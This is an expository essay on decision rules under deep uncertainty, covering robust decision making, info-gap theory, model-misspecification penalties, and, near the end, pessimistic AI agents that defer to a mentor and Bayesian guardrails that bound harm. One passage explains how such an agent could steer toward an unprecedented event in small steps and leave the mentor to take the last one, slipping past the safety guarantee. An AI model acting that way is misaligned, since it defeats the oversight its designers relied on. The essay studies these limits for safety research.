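| Total | 1,959 | 23,508 | 100% |

For each of the 23,508 futures, a computer model simulated 12 reservoirs month by month. The analysts used many measures of success, but two were central. Over any ten years, the Upper Basin had to let an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

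Under existing management, both goals failed in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions appear in the historical record. The Bureau of Reclamation set the Upper Basin's thresholds at 14 million for the long-term average and 11 million for the drought. Flows this low appeared only in the climate projections, so analysts using only past flows would have missed the danger.

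The analysts then assembled four portfolios of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One favoured reliability and another favoured the environment. A third included every measure from those two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. In the simulations, managers tracked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of river flow, and added the next measure on the list when these fell below set thresholds.

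In futures with declining supply, the reliability portfolio and the all-inclusive one left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, but they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year. A 2015 follow-on study by Bloom compared these adaptive plans with fixed ones. Existing management had high regret in dry futures, and building everything immediately had high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans did better across the range, though they built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

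Bloom also worked out when managers should revise the plan. If the river was following a path of low flow and severe drought, the basin would need measures totalling 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030. If the evidence then pointed to a severe decline, it would need more than 3.6 million during the following decade. Bloom had the planner assign a probability to each kind of future and update it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrived. In one simulation, the planner's estimate of the chance of avoiding any decline in supply fell from 25% to zero by 2040, but she still had not fully recognised how severe the decline was. Bloom's analysis also suggested that if the chance of a severe decline was around 30%, probably none of the measures would be enough, and the basin would need larger changes, such as water markets.

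After the study, the basin began developing the measures with the least regret. Water Politics reports that RAND identified conservation in cities, industry and farming as a high priority and said the basin should start it soon in any case.

### Factors that nobody included

The 23,508 futures differ only in flow, demand and operating rules, because those are the factors people chose to vary. Running the model more times does not reveal a factor that is missing from it. After an initial analysis, analysts may search more widely for futures in which their preferred plan fails, but this search varies the same factors.

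A debate about terrorism insurance shows how much one fixed assumption can matter. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 factors, including the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues report in their account of the method that almost any other assumption about this share reversed the official conclusion. RAND found this only because its analysts had thought to vary Congress's behaviour.

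RDM's developers accept that nobody can list every relevant factor in advance, so they expect people to propose new futures and plans as the analysis proceeds. Analysts can widen the list by including models with different structures, as the Colorado analysts did with their four sources of river flow. In the factory, the engineers could include both the wear model and the job-difficulty model instead of only varying the numbers within one.

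Another way is to involve people who disagree. In his 2021 lectures on the method, Lempert describes an exercise about a town beside a clean lake, where a new development would bring income and pollution. The analysts frame the problem under three worldviews with different values and beliefs. They find good plans for each, calculate those plans' regret under the other two, and look for a compromise. A factory that invited its machine operators to such an exercise might well hear about wear on the first day. This works only if at least one participant knows about the missing variable.

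Adaptive plans offer some protection even when nobody has thought of the missing variable. Suppose the factory uses the new setting on every machine for 200 runs, then lets the operators choose again if more than 30 runs fail. That limit, 15%, is just below the operators' past failure rate of 16%. If the naive model is right, the factory should expect 20 failures and has only about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. If the wear model is right, it should expect 40 failures and has about a 4% chance of staying within the limit and missing the problem. Under the wear model, the 200 runs would cause about 8 more failures than the operators would have had, compared with 40 more if the factory kept the new setting for 1,000 runs.

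This warning sign works for any hidden cause that makes machines on the new setting fail more often, because the factory monitors the outcome. Similarly, the level of Lake Mead will fall whether the cause is drought, extra demand or something missing from the model. But such signs don't cover outcomes that nobody monitors, such as corrosion from the coolant mist, and they may come too late to prevent permanent damage.

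Robustness against known futures may not protect against unknown ones. In the coolant example, when nobody thinks of wear, the new setting has fewer failures in every future the engineers consider, yet it is the harmful choice. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure they would endorse the argument that such robustness protects against unknown futures, and they find no clear evidence that RDM's developers make it.

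Lempert's recent work gives surprise a larger role. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that some transformation of society is inevitable after 75 years of rapid growth in human activity, and that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised". He recommends using many models, learning along the way and developing plans with the people they affect. In the essay *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, Lempert (2025) includes disruptive new technologies among the causes of this change. He thinks society needs experts more than ever, because unaided intuition will fail. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) combines foresight with historical hindsight for AI policy. Fast change strengthens the case against relying on one forecast, but it also makes the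 ensemble more likely to lack an important factor and leaves less time to respond to a warning.

### Does the method improve decisions?

RAND's examples show that the method can change plans. The California agency adopted an adaptive plan, and Congress renewed the insurance guarantee after a debate to which RAND says the analysis contributed significantly. But the water plan's drop from 120 failures to 25 comes from the same model that was used to design the improvements. If that model lacks an important variable, the real improvement could be much smaller.

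The Colorado case is hard to judge from what happened next. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, a 2022 paper on the basin, calls the severity and length of the continuing drought unexpected, although the 2012 study had included long droughts among its futures. In May 2023 the federal government and the states announced a plan for the Lower Basin to save 3 million acre-feet before 2026, with the federal government paying for 2.3 million of it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that storage in Lake Powell had continued to drop, raising concerns about hydropower, and that most of the conservation agreements expire in 2026. Identifying the danger years ahead did not prevent a shortage, but this doesn't show that RDM failed, since the states might have been less prepared without it.

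Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that experience would have to show whether RDM leads to better decisions. Lempert's 2019 chapter, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, still lists more extensive evaluation of its effectiveness as future work. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that existing studies examine how people use and perceive the tools, not the long-run results of their decisions, which may take decades to appear. Evidence that traditional forecasting fails doesn't settle whether RDM leads to better decisions, because it supports other alternatives to forecasting just as much.

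### Is "good enough" the right standard?

Because RDM lacks a track record, Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the rule behind it is reasonable in itself. They call the rule robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that stays good enough over the widest range of scenarios. The rule is appealing because a plan based on someone's best guess at the probabilities could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. Rules that consider only the best or worst cases have a different fault. If two tax policies do about equally well in those cases, but one does much better in between, such a rule can still favor the other because of a tiny difference in the best or worst case.

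However, saying that a plan succeeds over a "wider range" of futures requires a way to measure the range. Counting futures gives each one the same probability, although RDM's developers wanted to avoid relying on a single set of probabilities. In the coolant example, the new setting fails in 5% of the 486 futures. If the engineers consider only values of a from 50% to 90% and values of b of 10% or 20%, it fails in 24 of 60 futures, or 40%. In the Colorado study, the climate projections supply only 5.7% of the futures, so a plan that failed in all of those futures and no others would still succeed in 94% of the total. The Bureau of Reclamation warns readers not to interpret its results as probabilities, but ranking plans by the number of futures in which they succeed still gives every future equal weight.

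Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial answer, which applies when planners test a plan against many sets of probabilities instead of many futures. If the evidence doesn't single out one set as correct, the share of sets that favour a plan is not the probability that the plan is right. But RDM's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The answer also doesn't work when planners count futures directly, because exactly one future will happen.

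Robust satisficing means choosing a plan that is good enough in many scenarios, instead of the best in as many as possible. One advantage is that the result need not depend on how finely somebody has divided a policy into versions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each set of probabilities has a vote. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the mix appears on the ballot in two versions, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax wins. Approval voting avoids this because each voter can support every acceptable option, and robust satisficing works in a similar way.

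This advantage requires a fixed standard of "good enough", but RDM usually measures success by regret, which depends on the other options. Under the wear model, the new coolant setting has a regret of 5 points and just passes the factory's test. If a supplier offers a third setting that would fail in 12% of runs under that model, the new setting's regret rises to 8 points and it no longer passes, even though its failure rate is still 20%. If the test were a fixed limit on failures, the third setting would not affect whether the new one passes.

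Mogensen and Thorstad also prefer a fixed limit because a policy can have low regret even when its outcome is catastrophic. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could stop it, every policy would have zero regret. They are less certain that planners should use a "good enough" standard at all, because a voting method without such a threshold might do better than approval voting.

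## Choosing the plan that tolerates the most error: info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, based info-gap theory on a fixed limit of the kind that Mogensen and Thorstad prefer. The decision-maker states what outcome would be good enough, takes the best available model, and prefers the plan that can tolerate the largest error in that model and still be good enough. The theory needs no probabilities and no known worst case. The 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents it beside RDM as one of five approaches to planning. But the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against it since 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory" in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*.

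### The largest error a plan can tolerate

According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the theory grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical structures. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, begins with a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries a load along its length. The engineer has an estimate of the load per metre but doesn't know how far the real load departs from it. If the load is nowhere more than h above the estimate, the greatest bending moment is (estimate + h) × L² / 8, where L is the beam's length. The beam fails if this exceeds a critical value M, so the largest error it can tolerate is:

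h = 8M / L² − estimate

For a 4-metre beam with an estimated load of 100 newtons per metre and a critical moment of 400 newton-metres, h is 100. The load along the whole beam could reach double the estimate before the beam failed.

The general theory has the same parts:

- a best estimate of whatever is uncertain, which may be a number, a curve or a whole model
- for each size of error h, a set U(h) of all the possibilities within that error of the estimate
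- R(q, u), the result of plan q if the truth is u
- a requirement r, the worst result the decision-maker can accept

The sets are nested. U(0) contains only the estimate, and each larger h gives a set that includes all the smaller ones. Nobody has to say how large h might really be. When low results are better, as with failure rates, the robustness of a plan is:

robustness(q, r) = the largest h for which the maximum of R(q, u) over U(h) is at most r

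The decision-maker chooses the most robust plan. A stricter requirement always leaves less room for error, and a requirement equal to the predicted result leaves none. Ben-Haim therefore warns against choosing a plan for its predicted result, since even a slight error in the model could make the plan fall short of it.

A second measure, opportuneness, is the smallest h at which some possibility in U(h) would give a result far better than required, so a lower value is better. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, suggests using it to break ties between equally robust plans.

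### The coolant example

Let the naive model be the estimate, with failure rates of 10% on the new setting and 20% on the old. Let Λ, the cap on how far a hidden variable can shift the odds of choosing a setting, be the size of the error. (Λ starts at 1 instead of 0, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The highest failure rates that Λ allows are:

- new setting: 0.04 + 0.06 × Λ, up to Λ = 9
- old setting: 0.12 + 0.08 × Λ, up to Λ = 4, and 0.52 − 0.32 / Λ after that

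If failures must stay within 25% of runs, the new setting tolerates a Λ of up to 3.5 and the old one only (0.25 − 0.12) / 0.08, or about 1.6. Other requirements give these figures:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Largest Λ, new setting | Largest Λ, old setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Estimate already too high |
| 18% | 2.3 | Estimate already too high |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 6 | 3.5 |
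| 47.6% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 16 |
| 52% | 8 | No limit |

The new setting is more robust whenever the maximum acceptable failure rate is below 47.6%. The curves cross at that rate, near Λ = 7.3, because the log has more runs on the old setting, so fewer of that setting's outcomes are unknown. Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma, in which the new option looks better but is more uncertain, and he thinks the choice should depend on what the decision-maker needs. But by this reasoning, a factory would choose the old setting only if it could accept failures in nearly half its runs.

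The new setting actually fails in 20% of runs and the old one in 15%. With a limit of 25%, the rule chooses the new setting, which meets the limit but causes 5 more failures per 100 runs than the old one would. A limit of 18% leads to a worse mistake. The rule rejects the old setting because its estimated failure rate is 20%, and adopts the new one, which exceeds the limit when the old one would have met it.

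Opportuneness also favors the new setting. A failure rate of 7% becomes possible there at Λ = 2, but it is impossible on the old setting because the failures already in the log keep the rate at 12% or more.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst measures error. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) describes a common alternative called contamination, in which a share of the cases may depart from the model in any way. Suppose, for each setting, that a share h of the runs logged on the other setting would certainly have failed on it, and that the rest would have failed at its own logged rate. The worst-case failure rates are then 10% + 54% × h for the new setting and 20% + 32% × h for the old. With a limit of 40%, the new setting tolerates a share of 56% and the old one 62%. The old setting is more robust by this measure, though it was much less robust at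 the same limit when Λ was the measure. An agent that has never thought of wear has no grounds for preferring one measure to the other.

According to Ben-Haim, great robustness supports a decision only if the sets include, at some h, a realistic picture of the world. Both of these measures meet that condition for failures, since the sets include the true rates of 20% and 15% once h is large enough. If the engineers had let only the price of coolant vary, the sets would not have included the effect of wear at any h, and the new setting's robustness would not have supported choosing it.

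### Is info-gap theory a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim's 2006 book describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proved that the theory is a special case of maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for choosing the action whose worst outcome is best.

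The proof treats the choice as a game against Nature. The decision-maker names a plan and a size of error, and Nature then picks the worst possibility within that error. The decision-maker scores the size of the error if the plan still meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. In the factory example with a failure limit of 25%, naming the new setting and Λ = 3 scores 3, because no hidden variable of that strength can push failures above 22%. Naming the same setting and Λ = 4 scores zero, because Nature can choose a variable that causes 28% failures. The highest possible score is 3.5, with the new setting, which is also the info-gap answer.

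Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. In a min-max analysis, the analyst works out how bad the worst case is, and so must be able to set limits on what could happen. With info-gap, the analyst works out how wrong the models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which doesn't require knowing the maximum error. Ben-Haim adds that the two methods sometimes lead to the same policy, but not always.

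The coolant example supports him here. Suppose the engineers are sure that Λ is at most 8. The worst failure rates are then 52% on the new setting and 48% on the old, so an analyst who minimises the worst failure rate chooses the old setting. With a limit of 25% on the failure rate, info-gap still chooses the new one. This difference is compatible with Sniedovich's theorem, which concerns a maximin game with a different score. The theorem is correct and refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, but it doesn't show that the theory gives bad advice, and Sniedovich doesn't argue that it does. He writes that the flaw is relying on one estimate and the values around it, and that other methods use maximin properly.

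In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) also equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, which is the size of the smallest disturbance that would make a system unstable. Engineers and mathematicians have used this measure since about the 1960s, generally for small disturbances around a value they have reason to trust. His more serious objection follows from this usage.

### Searching outwards from a poor estimate

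Ben-Haim recommends his theory for cases where even the best models and data are highly uncertain. Sniedovich argues that in such cases the estimate may be little better than a guess, so there is no reason to expect the truth to be near it. An analysis that works outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure could miss most of what might happen.

Sniedovich supports this with a second theorem. A plan's robustness stays the same however far the possibilities extend beyond the point at which the plan first fails. In the factory, the figure of 3.5 for the new setting would be the same whether the upper limit on Λ were 4 or 400. The true Λ of 6 is in the region that the calculation does not cover, which he calls a "No Man's Land".

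Info-gap can also favour the wrong plan because it stops at the first failure. For example, one plan might meet the requirement in every model up to an error of 3 and in none beyond it, while another fails in a single unusual model at an error of 2 and succeeds in all the rest. Info-gap prefers the first plan, even though that plan fails in far more models.

Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides one unit of money between two securities and needs it to become worth at least 10. If the estimated values of the securities are 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put 60% of the money into the first, which tolerates an error of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the choice is to divide the money equally, which tolerates an error of 14.1. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the share for the first security rises from 0% to 100%. An investor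 with no confidence in the estimates has no reason to prefer one of these answers to another.

The choice between coolant settings is just as sensitive to the starting model. If we measure error in percentage points and keep the limit at 25%, the new setting tolerates an error of 15 points and the old one 5 when we start from the naive model. When we start from the wear model, the new setting tolerates 5 points and the old one 10. The agent cannot tell from the log which model to start from.

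In his 2012 article, Ben-Haim answers that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models, and that this doesn't make info-gap local. The analyst should trust a plan with small robustness only near the models, but can trust one with large robustness over a wide range, and what counts as large is a matter of judgement. This is a good defence of reporting a plan's robustness. If an engineer learns that the new setting is safe up to Λ = 3.5, she can ask whether a stronger hidden variable is plausible, much as she would with an E-value. It is a weaker defence of choosing the most robust plan, because even that plan's robustness may be small, and only outside knowledge of the likely error can show whether it is.

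Some users of the theory have tried to supply such knowledge. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) quotes a 2009 paper on flood risk by Hall and Harvey, who assume that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This assumption would justify searching near the estimate first. But it is a claim about likelihood, which the theory was meant to avoid, and an agent whose model is missing a confounder has little evidence for it.

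Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust plan is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. He gives the example of a decision-maker who knows exactly what will happen without a change. Making no change is certain to succeed if that outcome meets the requirement; otherwise it is certain to fail, so changing can't lower the chance of success.

The factory has a very similar option, which is to let the operators keep choosing. Their failure rate is 16%, and hidden confounding cannot distort that figure. If the limit is 18% or 25%, this option tolerates any Λ, so an info-gap agent would leave the operators in charge and avoid the harmful change. But if the limit is 15%, the operators' failure rate is too high, and the agent would pick the new setting, which tolerates a Λ of 1.8. Failures would then rise from 16% to 20%. Ben-Haim's argument that changing can't be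 worse holds only if missing the limit by a little is as bad as missing it by a lot.

### Info-gap and robust decision making on the same climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap theory and robust decision making (RDM) to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions. The climate may have a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. Nobody knows where it is, though policymakers may learn more over time.

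The comparison used a version of DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, from *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012). This version adds a possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, with large economic costs, if carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, the draft compared four emissions strategies over 2,662 combinations of values for four uncertain factors.

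The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Hall and colleagues write that the methods differ in the order of the steps in the analysis, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise information about probabilities.

The coolant example shows how the treatment of gains can change a recommendation. With a limit of 25%, the new setting ranks above the old under info-gap, and also under RDM when the only models considered are the naive, wear and job-difficulty models. With a limit of 50%, info-gap instead favors the old setting, which tolerates a Λ of 16. An RDM analyst who measures regret would still choose the new setting, because its largest regret is 5 points, compared with 20 for the old one. Regret counts every improvement the factory gives up, whereas info-gap robustness doesn't depend on how far a result is inside the limit.

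Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that a plan is safe. Both climate analyses used the same model, so both would omit any factor missing from it. In the factory, both methods wrongly select the new setting at any ordinary limit.

Sniedovich objected that with only 2,662 cases, the researchers could have checked every strategy in every case instead of searching outwards from an estimate. He also disputed the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the alternatives, since Ben-Haim's book tells readers to prefer the more robust decision. He suspected that the statement was an attempt to avoid his criticism. Even so, the draft's more modest account is easier to defend, because a curve that shows how much error each strategy can tolerate at each requirement is useful even to someone who would not choose the highest point on it.

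### Penalising models by their distance from a trusted set

The economists Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, also start from models they expect to be wrong. They divide models into structured and unstructured ones. Structured models have some scientific or practical motivation, and the decision-maker trusts them as useful approximations. Unstructured models are all the other probability distributions over the same states of the world. They have no such motivation and serve as a "protective belt" against errors in the structured models.

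The decision-maker values a plan by its worst case over every model, but adds a penalty that makes distant models count for less:

value of a plan = minimum over all models p of [expected utility under p + t × distance from p to the nearest trusted model]

The number t expresses the decision-maker's confidence in the trusted set. If t is infinite, only the trusted models count, and the rule becomes maximin over them. As t falls, the decision-maker gives more weight to models further away. To use this rule, the decision-maker has to choose a penalty for moving away from the trusted models, instead of the performance requirement used in info-gap.

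Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from conditions on how a reasonable person would rank plans. One plan is safely better than another if it does at least as well under every trusted model, after allowing for error in that model. This leaves many pairs of plans unranked, because the better plan differs from one trusted model to another. The rule above ranks the remaining pairs cautiously.

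The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. For a single chance of failure, with x the rate under the new model and f the rate under the trusted one, it is:

distance = x × ln(x / f) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) / (1 − f))

If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the worst case gives an adjusted loss of t × ln(1 − f + f × e^(1/t)). Suppose the factory trusts only the naive model. At t = 1, the adjusted losses are 0.16 for the new setting and 0.30 for the old. At t = 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.41. Distrusting the model more, by lowering t, raises both losses. But the formula increases with f at every t, so the new setting always has the lower loss and the agent's choice doesn't change.

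Adding the wear model to the trusted set has more effect. The new setting's worst trusted failure rate rises to 20%, the same as the old setting's under the naive model, and the two settings tie at every value of t. If the factory also trusts the job-difficulty model, under which the old setting fails in 25% of runs, the new setting is ahead again. The choice between the settings therefore depends on which models someone has thought to trust.

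A fixed limit on distance has a similar result. Watson and Holmes describe a rule from earlier work by Hansen and Thomas Sargent that uses the worst case within a given relative entropy of one reference model. The limit must be at least about 0.044 to allow for the new setting's true rate of 20%. At 0.044, the old setting's rate could also reach about 33%, so the agent would still choose the new setting.

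Distance does matter when one plan carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose that, under a trusted model, the new setting has a 10% chance of an ordinary failure and a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of wrecking a machine, a loss of 200. Its expected loss is 0.12, still below the old setting's 0.20. At t = 50, the adjusted losses are 0.37 and 0.20, so the agent keeps the old setting. Even slight doubt about the model is enough to change the choice, because a small increase in the chance of a wreck would add so much to the expected loss.

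This protection disappears if every trusted model gives a wreck zero probability, rather than a small one. Under relative entropy, any model that gives a wreck some probability is then infinitely far from the trusted models, so the agent ignores it at every finite t.

Distance to a model with a hidden confounder is also difficult to measure. If the states of the world are log entries, the distance between the naive model and the wear model is zero, even though their predictions differ by 10 points for what would happen if the factory imposed the new setting. To separate the models, the analyst has to define the states by how each run would end on each setting. The distance is then above zero, but the log cannot show whether the truth is closer to the wear model or the naive model.

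A distance between models can therefore represent how a missing variable affects outcomes that the models already include. The agent doesn't need to identify the variable, since wear, job difficulty and an unknown cause can all change the same failure rate. But the distance can't account for outcomes missing from the models: if the states record only failures on one machine, no model the agent considers, trusted or not, includes corrosion on the machine next door. The factory could add a state called "unexpected damage", with a small probability and a large loss, so that the rule takes it into account, but it would have to supply both numbers, as it would for a Bayesian catch-all.

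## Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

The rules in the previous section account for unexpected damage only if someone adds it to the models. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start with a class of models large enough to include almost any disaster a computer program could describe. Their agent plans for the worst of the models it finds plausible. This makes it reluctant to try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

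### How the pessimistic agent chooses

A world model gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. Rewards are between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is an average of its future rewards, with less weight on later ones. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world model by Bayes' rule and ranks the models from most to least probable.
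2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share, β.
3. It finds each policy's lowest expected value under the models it has kept, and selects the policy for which this is highest. That figure is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
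5. It defers to the mentor if this result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows the policy it selected.

Suppose the coolant agent gives the naive model a probability of 60%, the wear model 30% and the job-difficulty model 10%. It earns a reward of 1 for each run without a failure and considers only two policies: all machines on the new setting, or all on the old.

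| β | Models kept | Worst failure rate, new setting | Worst failure rate, old setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Naive | 10% | 20% | New |
| 0.8 | Naive and wear | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| 0.95 | All three | 20% | 25% | New |

More pessimism doesn't lead this agent to the old setting, because the third model makes the old setting look dangerous too.

The operators, who act as the mentor here, may still step in. The agent has no variable for wear, so it models them as choosing the new setting at random in 40% of runs. It expects 83% or 84% of their runs to succeed, depending on which world model it samples, compared with a pessimistic value of 80%. The agent defers when this gap exceeds a random amount. If that amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the agent would defer in just under 2% of runs.

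In the other runs, the agent would use the new setting and learn from the results. After 200 runs with 40 failures, as expected at the true rate of 20%, the odds favoring the wear model over the naive one would have risen by a factor of about 7,000, and the agent would switch to the old setting. But an agent can only learn this way if its mistakes do little harm.

### Three results

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world model is in the agent's class and that the mentor's true policy is among its models of the mentor. Each must have a prior probability above zero, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. They then prove two results that hold with probability 1:

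- In the long run, the value of the agent's own policy at least matches the mentor's, and it may be higher.
- The probability that the agent defers falls towards zero.

These results don't give a time by which their guarantees take effect. Some environments contain traps, meaning mistakes from which no policy can recover, so no limit set in advance on a learner's losses can hold in every possible environment.

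The third result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, w the prior probability of the true model, and c a positive constant that depends on E. Then:

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

This probability approaches 1 as β does. The designers don't have to describe E or even recognise it. The result requires the agent's class to include every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to check for E within similar limits.

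### Why the agent respects precedent

Suppose nobody has ever mixed the two coolants in one machine. We can then construct a world model that makes the same predictions as the true one until someone mixes them, and predicts zero reward forever after that.

Until someone mixes the coolants, both models fit the record equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at a constant, c. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far, because that model generated the data. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. The twin therefore retains some minimum probability too, and if β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin.

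Any policy that mixes the coolants now has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers another policy if one has a positive value and defers to the mentor if none does, so in either case it does not mix the coolants itself.

Earlier, the Bayesian agent got stuck because the log couldn't separate two models. Here the same limitation protects the factory, because no evidence can eliminate the twin before the first mixing. But β may have to be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 30% and the twin is a thousandth as probable, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.999997. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, which should raise the probability of the true model.

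The result also applies to the harmful change in the coolant example. If the operators have never run every machine on the new setting for a whole week, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid doing so. But they have never run every machine on the old setting for a whole week either, so the agent would avoid that too, although it is the better choice.

### When the true model is outside the class

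Cohen and Hutter's main example of a class is, roughly, the set of all world models that a program can compute. Some of these programs include a hidden variable that behaves like wear, so wear isn't missing from the class even if no engineer has ever thought of it. The agent doesn't need to observe or name this variable.

A practical agent has a shorter list of models, so a variable can again be missing from all of them. Suppose the list has only the naive and job-difficulty models. The new setting has fewer failures under both, so the agent chooses it at every β. The proof no longer applies because neither the true model nor its twin is on the list.

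The full version is impossible to run because it has infinitely many models to check. For the largest class, a program can approximate the models' probabilities from below but can't in general compute how close the estimates are. Planning is also impractical. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible sequence of actions and results up to some horizon. With two settings, two outcomes and a discount of 1% per run, it would need to look 459 runs ahead to estimate values to within 0.01. That gives 4⁴⁵⁹ sequences, which is a 277-digit number. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with very simple model classes, but they hope it will inspire workable approximations.

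The event E must also be something a program can detect from the agent's record and its next action. The record shows how long the factory has used the new coolant, but not whether mist is corroding the machine next door. The theorem can therefore cover the event "more than 5,000 hours on the new coolant". Covering that event gives no protection from damage that begins at a level of use the operators have already reached.

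### What the mentor must be like

The theorem limits only what the agent does. The mentor may still cause the event, and the theorem no longer applies to that event once it has a precedent. The factory therefore has to trust its operators to act safely, but it doesn't have to trust them to supervise the agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person watching an agent might not recognise that an unfamiliar series of actions leads to disaster, even if that person would never take those actions.

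Another of their proofs shows that a pessimistic agent doesn't simply imitate its mentor. In it, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. At any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer testing for a small bias towards heads will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is unfair, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. If β is high enough for the theorem to apply, the mentor probably makes the toss that convinces the observer. The agent can therefore bring an unprecedented event close through many small steps and leave the mentor to take the last one.

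The proofs also assume that the mentor's policy depends only on the record the agent sees. The operators don't meet this assumption, because they listen for wear, which the record omits. The agent would treat the results of their choices as ordinary evidence about the settings, so every run they led would repeat the log's misleading contrast between 10% and 20%. The agent might also be unable to match the mentor. If the new setting helped unworn machines and harmed worn ones, the operators could do better than any policy available to an agent that can't hear the difference.

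### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. It assumes that one of the agent's theories is right, but the agent doesn't know which. If the agent uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory, it can't underestimate the true risk. It ignores theories that have become too improbable, so that absurd ones don't determine the estimate.

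Their strongest result for general data works as follows. Go down the list of theories from the most probable, and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance of error. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

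This holds at every step and for every action. In the coolant example, the true theory is the wear model, with a prior of 30%. For 90% confidence, α must be below 3%, so the agent keeps all three models. The limit on the failure rate is then 20% for the new setting and 25% for the old. Both limits are correct, since the true rates are 20% for the new setting and 15% for the old. But a guardrail that blocked any action with a limit above 22% would block the old setting and allow the new one.

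Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory becomes the most probable with enough data, so the agent can use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. This result requires every theory to predict different data, so it doesn't apply to hidden confounding of this kind, where the naive and wear models predict the same log. The rule with α allows theories to make the same predictions. The log can't raise the wear model's probability above its prior, but it can't remove the model from the list either.

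They tested several guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards. Any reward above a threshold set off an explosion and ended the episode. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as simply averaging the theories' estimates of harm. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

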